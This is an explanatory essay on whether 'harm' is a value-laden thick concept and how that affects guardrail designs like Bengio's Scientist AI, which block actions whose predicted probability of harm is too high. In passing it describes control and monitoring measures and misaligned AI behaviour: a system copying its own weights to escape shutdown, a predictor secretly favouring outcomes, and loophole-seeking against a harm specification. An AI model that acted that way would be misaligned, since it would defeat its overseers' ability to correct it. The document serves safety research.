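# Harm as a Value-Laden Concept in Questions Put to AI Predictors

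## How an AI predictor is asked for the probability of harm

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence safe place a checkpoint, called a guardrail, between an AI system and the world. Before the system acts, a second program estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Since 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked on a version that uses "harm" in its ordinary English sense instead of defining it with a formula, so the second program has to learn from human writing what the word covers.

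"Harm" is an odd word to use in a question to a forecasting program, because saying that a flood harmed a farmer both reports an event and rates it as bad for him. Concepts that combine a report with a rating are called thick concepts, and philosophers dispute whether the two can be separated. A harm predicate is a phrase such as "causes harm", put to a predictor as something true or false of an action, and its extension is the set of cases to which it applies. If deciding which cases belong in the extension requires a value judgment, then the predictor's probability of harm depends on that judgment, however careful the program's builders were.

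Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, and calls his design Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest formal account of it. This theoretical paper lists requirements that a finished system would have to meet and argues for what would follow if it met them. Some parts have not been built, including the program that would sort the training data.

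### Statements and their probabilities

A typical chatbot starts as a language model, which learns to predict the next fragment of human text. Its makers then train it further to give answers that people rate well. Bengio thinks both stages teach the system goals that nobody chose, because human text reflects human drives and training for approval rewards answers for their effect on the reader. He wants the core of Scientist AI to have the narrower task of taking a statement about the world, with other statements as context, and returning the probability that the statement is true. He explained this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast.

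Each statement names a true-or-false variable, which Bengio and colleagues call a statement-variable. The predictor, Q, answers queries of the form Q(y | x), the probability of y given x. Its target is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions, then reweights each model by how well it explains a fixed body of data. No computer can do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. For a hard query, the network can also work in steps. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes sets of unobserved statements that might bear on the answer, Q estimates how probable they are, and the system averages over several sets.

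Bengio and colleagues let a sentence name a variable only if it is a valid statement, meaning that it describes a property of the world that either holds or does not. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" does not qualify, because it claims nothing. "Red is the best color" has the grammar of a claim, but on their reading it expresses a preference, so it does not qualify either. Specifying whose preference it is makes it a valid statement, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others."

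The harm event, written H, is the true-or-false variable whose probability the guardrail checks. It must be a valid statement or a combination of valid statements joined with "and" and "not". A designer who enters "the action causes harm to someone" therefore assumes that this sentence qualifies, like the one about rain and unlike the one about red. The harm sentence resembles both. It rates outcomes as worse or better, as the sentence about red does, but people argue over it using evidence such as X-rays and bank statements, much as they would use a gauge to argue over rain. Bengio and colleagues give examples of statements that qualify and statements that don't, but no procedure for telling them apart.

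### What someone said and what is so

The design has three stages, ingestion, prediction and deployment, and its treatment of harm begins with ingestion. Before training, a sorting program would turn all raw text into records of two kinds. By default, it would enter a written sentence as a communication act, a record of who said it, where and when, which leaves open whether it is true. Far fewer records would use factual syntax, which presents a sentence as a claim about the world and is used for direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs that someone has run. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can be entered as a fact, while the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would be entered only as something the Society said in its FAQ in 2025.

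Factual syntax is also used for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables. Under Requirement 4.6 of *Safety from Honesty*, whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts some claim x, the Explainer must include the truth of x among the latent variables. Suppose the dataset records that a columnist wrote "the rent law harmed tenants". To explain why that sentence appeared, the system must assign a probability to the claim that the law harmed tenants. It may also weigh other explanations, such as that the columnist is a landlord or that the newspaper opposes the government. Training then adjusts the probability according to how well the claim helps explain this record and everything else in the data on the same subject. The requirement is meant to keep the network from learning only to imitate. If a system were trained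 mostly on communication acts and had to predict only those, it would learn what people say about rent laws, but training would not push it to distinguish that from what the laws do.

Questions about harm depend almost entirely on this machinery, because direct measurements of harm are scarce. A rain gauge yields factual records, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for questions about what people want, or about psychology and society, there are usually only communication acts, and these often contradict one another. A latent variable such as "the rent law harmed tenants" then gets its meaning from its place in a web of paraphrases, translations, entailments, contradictions and whatever measurements exist. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic anchoring. They expect it to work because a misread variable would fit the rest of the web badly, but they list this as an assumption to be tested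 by experiment.

They also anticipate the objection that the procedure assumes contested moral claims are true or false. They reply that the dataset takes no side, because "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false on any philosophical view. They add that even if moral claims do have truth values, the system is not guaranteed to converge on them, and that their argument for accuracy covers only determinate claims. This is a sound defence of the data, but it helps less with the guardrail, whose question is phrased as a factual one. The guardrail needs the probability that harm will occur. The probability that somebody will say so is no substitute, since the design is meant to avoid predicting what people say. The reply therefore leaves open whether H is a determinate claim.

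### A forecast and a classification

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's correspondence finds authentic records of an official's bribery and proposes to send them to the regulator. Everyone who looks at the case agrees that the official will then lose the job with probability 0.9. Does sending the records cause harm?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show one way to get from such a forecast to a probability of harm. They take a simple setting in which the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′. A theory of the world, τ, supplies the probability of each next state. Then

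P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. (The published formula also sums over the reward that the agent receives, which drops out here.) In words: take each state that might come next, multiply its probability by the probability that such a state counts as harmful, and add up the products.

P_τ is a forecast, so one can check it by waiting to see what happens and, over many cases, whether events forecast at 0.9 occur nine times in ten. P_harm is a classification of whether the resulting state, as described, counts as harm. Waiting does not help to check this classification, at least if the description is already complete.

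A simple version of the bribery case has two next states, job lost and job kept, and treats the second as harmless. The formula then gives a probability of harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if losing the job certainly counts as harm, and 0 if it certainly does not. If a classifier assigns a 0.5 probability that losing the job counts as harm, the result is 0.45. People who agree exactly on the forecast can therefore arrive at any figure between 0 and 0.9, and further evidence about the regulator, the records or the official's employer need not bring them closer together.

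The formula also requires the description of the state to include everything that bears on harm, so choosing what to include is part of deciding what harm is. Harm in this setting depends only on s′, which means that two histories ending in the same state get the same verdict. For example, an exposed bribe-taker and the victim of a forged dossier can both end up in the state "The official has no job." Anyone who thinks the difference between them bears on harm has to include the history in the state, along with anything else that might matter, such as how the official would have fared otherwise.

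In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave open where P_harm comes from. They require only that harm be a true-or-false event, and they mention several possible sources: a fixed specification, a record of harm that forms part of the observed state, or a language model with knowledge of human preferences, which might generate the specification "perhaps unreliably". Their experiment uses the easiest case. An agent chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards, and harm occurs when a reward exceeds a set limit, at which point the device "explodes" and the episode ends. Classifying a state requires only comparing two numbers, so the experiment tests how well a guardrail works when forecasts are uncertain but does not test disputed classifications.

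In *Safety from Honesty*, the two factors no longer appear separately. The guardrail queries Q for the probability of H and gets back one number, which still combines a forecast with a classification. A person who reads 0.45 cannot tell from the number alone whether the predictor's uncertainty is about the regulator or about the meaning of "harm".

### Two rules for blocking an action

The guardrail in the Bayesian Oracle paper rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a fixed threshold, C. Bengio and colleagues try several ways of computing that probability. One averages over all theories in proportion to their plausibility, while others use the theory that predicts the most harm among those still plausible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of rule for answers to questions, with the system withholding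 an answer if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

A threshold of this sort applies to each action separately, so it allows the total risk to grow over many actions. With C at 0.1, an agent may take a 10 per cent risk with every action. If it did so at each of the 25 steps of an episode in the experiment, it would have about a 93 per cent chance of setting off at least one explosion. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many episodes ended badly at that setting.

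The 2026 rule is relative. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it abstains, converts both to log-odds, and subtracts the second from the first. It withholds the answer if release raises the log-odds of H by at least a set amount, α. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which gives log-odds of about 2.2, while an even chance has log-odds of 0. Going from an even chance to 0.9 therefore adds about 2.2. Going from one in a million to nine in a million adds the same amount, though a threshold of C = 0.1 would allow that change.

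Subtraction also removes harm that would have happened anyway, so the relative rule counts only what release adds. In a city under bombardment, the probability that someone comes to harm is close to 1 whatever the system does, and a fixed threshold on that event would block even a weather report. Because small increases can add up, Bengio and colleagues set a further limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment. They describe this limit, too, as one for people to set on normative grounds.

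The harm that release adds depends on the alternative it is compared with. Bengio and colleagues choose abstention, which they say assumes a setting where withholding is the conservative option. Where abstaining carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and where the guardrail judges actions, someone has to supply a conservative default action. Abstaining carries such risks in the bribery case, because if the records stay where they are, a corrupt official stays in office and the people who depend on that office continue to bear the consequences. Whether they too suffer harm is again a matter of classification, and any harm to them counts toward the baseline that is subtracted from the harm under release.

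### Who says what harm is

Much of the research on AI that is safe by design requires a mathematical formula that equals 1 when harm happens and 0 when it does not. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is essentially impossible in domains that involve humans and society, because nobody has formalised what harm means, and that requiring such a formula would be foolish. He relies instead on natural language and a predictor that can represent several interpretations of a sentence at once. He expects this to make the system cautious, but that claim needs separate examination.

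Two years earlier, Bengio had rejected a different approach, which was to ask people to label examples of harm. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* counts harm among a set of "difficult-to-define concepts" and argues that a system could too easily overfit the labels, learning the peculiarities of the examples and missing the idea behind them. Bengio proposed that the AI instead consider every plausible interpretation of harm, given all of recorded human culture. People might first clarify in words which kind of harm they care about, through a democratic process or by pointing to a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. How to turn such a sentence into a variable with a probability was then an unsolved problem. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* still lists it among the open questions and suggests that a system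 might learn a spread of formal interpretations for each sentence.

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that choosing H is a normative decision that humans should make. They do not say how humans should make it, and they call the question very difficult. They think a specification of harm that could withstand a capable system's search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they think an imperfect H is workable in their framework, because the choice of H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

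Calling the choice normative is ambiguous, as their own sample events show. In one, H is the event that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to an external server. In another, resources have concentrated in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Choosing to prevent such events is a value judgment by the designer, but an engineer who doesn't share the designer's values could still settle from the server logs whether the copying took place, even if "meaningfully" leaves some room for argument. The sample event for a mental-health chatbot is severe mental-health harm that affects a given number of initially healthy users. Because this event is defined in terms of harm, the predictor still has to decide, case by case, which changes in a person's state of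 mind are harms and which of those are severe.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Bengio and colleagues call their predictor disinterested and its prior neutral. A reader could easily take this to mean that the probability of harm is free of values. These terms can refer to three different properties.

A harm predicate is neutral in content if one can determine which outcomes it covers without making a value judgment. "The official loses the job" is clearly neutral, but people dispute whether "the official suffers harm" is. If a predicate is not neutral, it is not neutral for any predictor, human or artificial, because the question itself requires a value judgment.

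A probability is neutral in endorsement if giving it does not commit the predictor to the value judgment in a word such as "harm". A historian can say that a remark was probably blasphemous by the standards of a medieval court without holding anything sacred. It is less clear that someone can say in their own voice that an action will probably harm a person without taking a view on whether anything bad will happen to that person.

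A third property claimed for the design is neutrality about consequences, meaning that nobody trained the predictor to prefer any outcome of its own answers. Requirement 3.36 of *Safety from Honesty* rules out any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what follows when people use its answers. The ban covers even well-meant signals, so training may correct the predictor for misjudging how likely H is, but may not reward it for preventing H. The guardrail is responsible for avoiding harm. Bengio and colleagues describe it as deliberately sensitive to consequences, and it sits outside the predictor, where people can audit it.

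They also define this kind of neutrality mathematically. The possible futures can be reshuffled in ways that keep the past fixed and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such reshuffling, its answers stay the same once the questions are relabeled to match. They prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has this property, and they require the training process to respect the same symmetry. A predictor that secretly wanted the official dismissed would tend to break this symmetry by treating two futures differently when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

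That requirement does not settle what "harm" covers. Suppose the predictor is perfectly indifferent to the official's career and its forecast of 0.9 is as good as a forecast can be. One person points out that the official will lose an income, a reputation and probably a profession, and will be far worse off. Another replies that nobody is harmed by losing a post that they were selling. The two agree about the records and the regulator but disagree about whether the official is harmed, and the guardrail still requires the predictor to return a probability of harm.

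## Whether harm is a thick concept

Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about words that describe and evaluate at the same time. Their early examples were words for conduct, such as "rude". Many of them then accepted an is-ought gap, the principle that purely factual premises never entail an evaluation. Philippa Foot attacked this principle in *Moral Arguments* (1958). It is a matter of fact whether a guest has caused offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot held that anyone who accepts that he has, but denies that he was rude, contradicts himself. But calling the guest rude also condemns him, much as calling him bad would. If Foot was right, a fact about offence entails a condemnation.

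The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes R. M. Hare's reply to Foot, which uses an ethnic slur as a counterexample. By Foot's reasoning, anyone who accepts that a man is a native of Germany must accept that he is a "kraut" and therefore despise him, which is absurd. The same objection applies to "lewd", since a person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. Hare thought that speakers could use such a word to describe something without expressing the attitude, for instance by using a certain tone of voice. Foot's own paper had suggested an answer, which is that a prune is still a prune even if someone who hates the word insists on saying "dried plum".

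Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples include treachery, brutality and courage. He described such concepts as "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on what happened, and "action-guiding", because when one applies it often gives someone a reason to act. Thin concepts such as "wrong" and "good" also guide action, but they describe little. Calling an act selfish describes it more fully than calling it bad, because a selfish act must involve putting oneself first.

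Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as an example of a thick concept in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher and need not add that cruelty is bad in a teacher. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked rebellions uses the word to help explain events. Putnam concluded that no sharp line separates the factual use from the evaluative one. "Harm" also has both uses. "Smoking harms the lungs" can be used both to help explain a death rate and to warn smokers.

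### In the meaning or in the use

Philosophers who accept that "cruel" both describes and evaluates still disagree about how it evaluates. On the semantic view, the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, so "the king was cruel" is false if there was nothing bad about what the king did. On pragmatic views, the sentence only describes the king, and listeners infer the evaluation because they know how people normally use the word.

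If evaluation is part of the meaning of "harm", then "the dismissal harmed the official" is true only if something bad happened to him, and a predictor must estimate how likely that is to estimate the probability that the sentence is true. If speakers merely convey the evaluation when they use the word, the predicate is neutral in content and the sentence could be true or false on descriptive grounds alone, even if the word leaves an impression of disapproval.

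Linguists separate what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by testing whether the speaker can cancel the message. "There is the door" can be a way of telling someone to leave, but a speaker can add "I am not saying you should leave" without contradiction. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of message a conversational implicature, which listeners work out from the words and the setting. An entailment cannot be cancelled, so a speaker who says that Tom is a bachelor cannot then deny saying that he is unmarried.

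Another test puts the word into questions, negations and conditionals, which don't assert what the original sentence asserts. Pekka Väyrynen, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* in 2025, uses the example of "chaste". People who see nothing good in sexual restraint as such avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", asking "Is Isolde chaste?" and saying that she isn't. If the praise were part of what the sentence asserts, it should disappear when the sentence becomes a question. Linguists say that content that remains in these cases "projects", and they take this as a sign that the content is in the background of what the sentence asserts.

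Speakers can also set an evaluation aside less bluntly. Väyrynen borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which someone complains that a carnival was fun but not lewd and hopes next year's will be lewd. The speaker seems to use "lewd" literally but without the usual disapproval. The example is awkward for the semantic view, whose defenders may have to say that the sentence is defective or that "lewd" is not used literally.

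Some philosophers compare the evaluation to the contrast that "but" adds to "tall but agile", which would be just as true with "and". Others compare it to a presupposition, such as the one in "I don't regret joining the party" that the speaker joined. Väyrynen argues instead that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". Speakers assert that the word applies to something and take for granted that such things are good or bad, until someone objects. On this view, the evaluation is a standing expectation about how people talk, which could explain why it survives in questions and why a speaker can sometimes drop it.

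### A cancellation experiment

Most of this debate relies on philosophers' own sense of which sentences sound wrong, but Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, collected other people's judgments. They recruited 868 native English speakers online, trained them in what "contradict" means, and excluded 89 who failed the training, leaving 779. Each participant read sentences of only one type and rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"), whether the speaker contradicted herself.

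The twelve thick words were all adjectives, six negative (such as "cruel", "rude" and "selfish") and six positive (such as "honest", "friendly" and "generous"). A typical sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Other groups judged sentences in which the speaker cancelled an implicature, for instance by denying that "some of the cookies" meant "not all of them", or tried to cancel an entailment, for instance by calling something a couch while denying that it was furniture.

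| What the speaker tried to cancel | Mean contradiction rating (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Implicature that depends on the particular setting | 2.70 |
| Implicature that holds across most settings | 3.04 |
| Evaluation in a positive thick word, of behaviour / of character | 5.98 / 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a negative thick word, of behaviour / of character | 7.29 / 7.21 |
| Entailment | 7.33 |

When positive and negative words were pooled, the thick words scored slightly below entailments and far above implicatures. This didn't exactly match either view's prediction, but Willemsen and Reuter read it as favouring the semantic view. The gap between thick words and entailments came from the positive words, as ratings for the negative ones did not differ significantly from those for entailments. One explanation they consider is that people can easily imagine someone who is too honest but struggle to imagine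 someone whose cruelty is a merit.

The experiment counts against treating the evaluation as an ordinary conversational implicature. It is weaker evidence against the other pragmatic views, as Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge, because presuppositions are also hard to cancel. Väyrynen adds that they tested only blunt denials, and that subtler ones like the denial in the carnival example might have given different results. They also left out words whose values many people reject, such as religious and sexual terms. They did not test "harm" or "harmful", though their method could be used to do so.

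### "Harm" under the same tests

Their template gives different results with "harm", depending on whether the speaker denies criticising the act or denies that it had a bad effect on the person harmed. "Amy harmed Ben, but by that I am not saying something negative about what Amy did" makes sense. Amy may have applied for the job Ben wanted and been the better candidate. "Amy harmed Ben, but by that I am not saying that anything bad happened to Ben" sounds like a contradiction. "It harmed him, but there was nothing bad about it" is ambiguous. It is acceptable if "nothing bad" refers to the act, but hard to understand if it means that nothing about the event was bad for him.

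Calling behaviour "rude" evaluates the behaviour itself, while calling it a "harm" evaluates its effect on someone. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's distinction between global and embedded evaluations, which Väyrynen reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this case. They analyse a courageous act, roughly, as a good act in which the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the evil of that harm. The judgment that the act is good is global because it governs the whole concept, while the judgment about what counts as a good worth the risk is embedded in the description. On this distinction, "harms" carries an embedded evaluation, that something is bad for someone, but no global evaluation of the act. Most of the published tests concern global evaluations, and even someone who denies that praise is part of the meaning of "courageous" can accept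 that its meaning contains an embedded evaluation. It is therefore consistent to hold that the evaluation in "cruel" is conveyed pragmatically and that the evaluation in "harm" is part of the word's meaning.

Questions and negations support the same conclusion. People who reject the values behind "chaste" avoid the word, but people who reject a particular claim of harm just deny it. A secular relative who is asked whether a daughter's marriage outside her religion harmed her says that it didn't, and does not object to the word, because the question asks for an evaluation rather than assuming one. People with different values therefore tend to share the word "harm" but apply it to different cases, so their disagreement in values appears in the data as a disagreement about what counts as harm.

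"The blockade hasn't harmed the enemy yet, but I hope it will by spring" is a coherent wartime counterpart to the carnival sentence, and the speaker doesn't disapprove of the harm. The speaker hopes for harm because it would be bad for the enemy, so the wish involves a judgment about the enemy's welfare but no moral objection. By contrast, "Whether or not anything bad happened to him, he certainly suffered harm" sounds confused unless "harm" is used to mean something medical, such as tissue damage.

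An oncologist can say "The drug harms the tumour" with satisfaction, and few people would infer that anything bad had happened to someone. This looks like better evidence for a purely descriptive meaning. The simplest explanation is that "harms" here means "damages". Another is that living tissue has a good of its own. *Environmental Atrocities and Non-Sentient Life* (2004) argues that living things without feelings can suffer even intolerable harm, but insists that causing extreme harm is not always wrong. On either explanation, a speaker can use "harm" without condemning the act, but a doctor who says the drug harmed the patient may still be reporting more than a change in tissue.

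"A justified harm" is not a contradiction. A surgeon may justifiably break a rib to reach a heart, and a court may justifiably imprison a robber. This is evidence against the view that harm is always wrong all things considered, but it is compatible with the weaker view that harm always counts against an action, though other reasons can outweigh it.

### Damage, injury and wrong

Three neighbouring words make the position of "harm" easier to see.

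| Word | Can it happen to a toaster? | "…but it was in no way bad for him" | "A justified…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Injury | No | Acceptable in a medical report, otherwise strained | Acceptable |
| Harm | Only loosely | Contradictory | Acceptable |
| Wrong | No | Acceptable | Strained |

"Damage" describes a change in a thing, usually an unwelcome one. It may resemble the word "sunny". In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen class "sunny" as merely associated with value, unlike thick adjectives such as "courageous". Their evidence comes from large collections of text, where the modifiers "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluative side of a word.

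In medicine, "injury" means a bodily condition that a doctor can diagnose without asking whether it was bad for the patient. A soldier who breaks a toe and so misses the battle in which his unit dies was clearly injured, but people can argue over whether the injury harmed him. In law, "injury" also has an older meaning, closer to "wrong", which survives in the maxim that no injury is done to a willing person. A trespasser who crosses a field without changing it wrongs the owner, but the owner may be no worse off. Calling something a harm therefore implies more about a person's welfare than calling it damage or an injury, and less about anyone's duty than calling it a wrong.

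### A purely descriptive harm

Philosophers who write about harm have mostly debated its evaluative content under labels other than "thick", such as "normative", "value-term" and "moralised". McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, come close to a descriptive account by grounding harm in absolute needs, which a living thing cannot give up. A hunger striker, for example, still needs the food they refuse. They hold that a true statement of such a need is not a value judgment, because it describes how an organism depends on something.

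On their account, someone harms an organism by causing or prolonging either damage that impairs its powers to meet its needs or surroundings that interfere with those powers. A jaguar that breaks a tooth is harmed because it hunts less well. A purely cosmetic mark is damage without harm. Keeping the jaguar in a zoo typically harms it, even if it eats more regularly there, because it can no longer hunt. A biologist could settle most of this by observation.

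If the account is right, harm has the structure that Foot claimed for rudeness, because facts that anyone can check would establish that something bad has happened to an organism. That would make harm much easier for a predictor to handle. But the account is less descriptive for people. McLeod and colleagues add two moral powers from the political philosopher John Rawls: the capacity to judge what is just and the capacity to form a conception of a good life. An action can harm people by interfering with the "full and informed" exercise of these powers, and McLeod and colleagues grant that normative notions play a larger part in what people need as citizens.

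Their definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. It excludes offence and other unpleasant reactions, so that a state permitted to prevent harm cannot use that permission to suppress speech. It also excludes a fleeting pain that leaves a person's powers intact. If the dismissed official is rich and loses only his good name, he is harmed on their account only if the loss hinders a power he needs, whereas most people would say at once that a ruined reputation is a harm. Their account could serve as a definition to give a predictor, but it is less convincing as a description of how people use the word in the writing a predictor would draw on.

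### Bad for whom, and by whose lights

*Harm as negative prudential value* defends the view that the cancellation tests support. It argues that when people say someone suffered harm, they mean at least that something bad happened to that person. "Bad" here means bad for someone, which philosophers call prudential evaluation, whereas a bad film need not be bad for anyone. A toaster has no welfare, so one can damage it but not harm it. The example is directed against Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that anything with a good way of being the kind of thing it is can suffer harm, which on this reading includes toasters.

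Some philosophers hope to keep values out by defining harm as being worse off, compared with an earlier time or with what would otherwise have happened, and leaving open what makes a life go well. The same paper casts doubt on this approach. Nobody can apply "worse off" to a case without some view of what being well off involves, so even the first example requires a value judgment. The philosopher Ben Bradley goes further and concludes that moral theory should drop the concept of harm, because it depends on theories of welfare and because the existing definitions fail.

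People who agree that harm is prudentially evaluative can still disagree about whose evaluation counts. *Harm as negative prudential value* holds that the subject's own evaluation does. On this view, if a vegan enjoys a meal without knowing that it contains meat, the meal harms her, because she disvalues eating animals. Jerome Wakefield, who analyses mental disorders as harmful dysfunctions, holds that society's evaluation counts. He calls "harmful" a "value-term based on social norms" (quoted in *On Harm*, 2021). McLeod and colleagues give neither the subject nor society the final say, because both can be mistaken about what a person needs.

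The same act can count as harm under one of these standards but not under another. If a depressed teenager has come to see sleeplessness as a mark of seriousness, a mental-health chatbot that encourages it may do no harm by her own standard, while doing serious harm by social norms and by the standard of need. An advantage of using the subject's own standard is that what a particular person disvalues is a psychological fact. Bengio and colleagues do something similar when they turn "red is the best color" into a statement about what Yoshua prefers. But the designer has then chosen one evaluative standard over others, and the ordinary meaning of "harm" does not specify which one to use.

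### Harm that only wrongs can cause

Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984), his study of the limits of criminal law. Harming someone can mean setting back their interests, or it can mean wronging them by violating a right without justification or excuse. The trespasser in the empty field wrongs the owner without setting back the owner's interests, while Amy sets back Ben's interests by winning the job he wanted but does not wrong him. Feinberg proposed that criminal law should count only wrongful setbacks to interests as harm. This moralised sense of harm supports the person who denies that the official in the bribery case is harmed, since he had no right to a post that he was selling.

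Joseph Raz made a stronger claim, which Tahzib quotes in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. Raz held that causing harm "entails by its very meaning that the action is prima facie wrong", that is, wrong unless something outweighs it. He also held that a person can be harmed by ending up worse off than he should be, even if he is no worse off than before. On this view, a government that fails in a duty to improve someone's life harms that person.

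Tahzib points out that if harm depends on what people are owed, one needs a moral theory before one can say what is harmful. Calling something harmful then states the theory's conclusion but doesn't support the theory. Very different theories can fit this account of harm. Tahzib imagines an inquisitor who reasons that people have an interest in salvation, that government therefore has a duty to suppress heresy, and that failing in this duty harms those it should protect. Tahzib suggests excluding the inquisitor by allowing only minimally plausible moral theories, but someone has to decide which theories those are. Feinberg similarly conceded that the harm principle is a "mere empty receptacle" until lawmakers supply its normative content.

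Raz's claim about the meaning of "harm" is consistent with the phrase "a justified harm", since a prima facie wrong can be justified. It fits other uses of the word less well. A flood harms a farmer without anyone doing anything wrong. An egoist who sees no reason to care about other people can still understand "harm", predict it accurately and plan it, which would be puzzling if the word's meaning included a moral objection. The claim that causing harm is prima facie wrong is better understood as a moral principle that most people accept about harm. This criticism does not apply to Feinberg's narrower definition, because he offered it as a tool for lawmakers.

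A guardrail that used moralised harm, which counts only wrongful setbacks, would also carry a practical danger. The predictor would have to judge whether a setback was deserved, and it would assign a probability of harm near zero to a killing it judged justified.

### How thick is "harm"?

Whether prudential evaluation is enough to make a concept thick depends partly on how one defines thickness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Väyrynen lists "shrewd" and "imprudent" among thick concepts, and neither is primarily a moral term. A definition that required moral evaluation would exclude "imprudent" as well as "harm". "Harm" also meets Williams's condition about action, since if a drug would harm someone, that person normally has a reason not to take it.

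A better reason for doubt is that "harm" may describe too little. If it meant only "bad for someone", it would be a thin concept, the prudential counterpart of "wrong". It conveys very little about what happened compared with "cruel". A broken leg, a libel and a lost pension can all be harms, yet they share hardly any non-evaluative features. But the word does have some descriptive content, because it requires a subject that can fare badly and normally implies that something happened to that subject or kept it in a bad condition. McLeod and colleagues point out that a bad state need not be a harm, and give the example of a medical condition that a patient has always had. Theories of harm differ on how much more the word requires.

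Some philosophers think that thick and thin concepts differ only in degree. On that view, "harm" is thick but near the thin end, with more descriptive content than "bad" and less than "cruel". Someone who draws a strict boundary could class it as thin, but that would not make it more neutral, because values determine more of what a thinner concept applies to. The view that "harm" is merely descriptive has the least support from the tests, except in loose uses such as the sentence about the tumour.

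### One word, several kinds of dispute

So far "harm" has covered damage to a tumour, a setback to a person and a wrong, which may seem too much for one concept. The word is also both a verb and a noun. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, asks when an event harms someone, while *Harm as negative prudential value* starts from what it is to undergo harm, arguing that to cause harm is just to cause someone to undergo it. These two uses are related in the same way as "burn" for the act and "burn" for the wound. A setback and a wrong are more distinct, because "He harmed her in one sense but not in the other" can be plainly true.

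Some disagreements about the official come from this ambiguity and end when the speakers explain what they mean. If one person means that he is worse off and the other means that nobody wronged him, both can be right. But a third person might say that exposure was good for the official, much as Socrates argues in Plato's *Gorgias* that a wrongdoer who escapes punishment is worse off than one who receives it. The third person uses "harm" in the same prudential sense as the first but denies that the official was harmed. A definition of "harm" can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

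Vagueness is a separate issue. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and people who agree on everything else may be unsure where to draw the line. "Harm" is vague about how large a loss must be. It is unclear, for example, whether a day's delay in the official's salary would count. A designer could remove that uncertainty by setting a minimum loss, but that would not settle the argument with Socrates.

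W. B. Gallie described disputes that go on in this way in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a sporting title that goes to the team that plays best, with no agreed method of scoring. Each team's supporters judge by the style their own side favours and call their team the true champion. His real examples included democracy, art and social justice. A concept of this kind marks something as a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and its standards can shift as circumstances change. Each side knows that others reject its use of the term and defends that use against theirs. Gallie added that all sides must trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and that continued competition might plausibly develop the original achievement further. Otherwise, he thought, they might be talking about different things.

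"Harm" meets some of these conditions. Its parts include pain, lost abilities, lost property and lost standing, which people rank differently, and its definition has long been disputed. The Blog of the APA's *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (2023) lists disagreements over whether harm involves a comparison, whether it is a state or an event, and whether philosophy should keep the concept at all. It also cites Shannon Dea's complaint that the standard accounts are "highly idealized" and rely heavily on thought experiments. But harm is not an achievement, and people who use the concept do not trace it back to a shared exemplar. It is essentially contested only in the looser sense many writers now use, which is that people keep disagreeing about how to apply the concept properly because they hold different values.

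A concept can be thick without being contested even in this sense. The members of a small village may agree completely about what is rude, and they still condemn an act when they call it rude. If everyone in a society agreed on what makes a life go well, they would have few disputes about what counts as harm, and a predictor trained on their writing could learn a consistent pattern. The concept would be just as evaluative, and the pattern's consistency would show only that the writers shared values.

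## Rival accounts of what counts as harm

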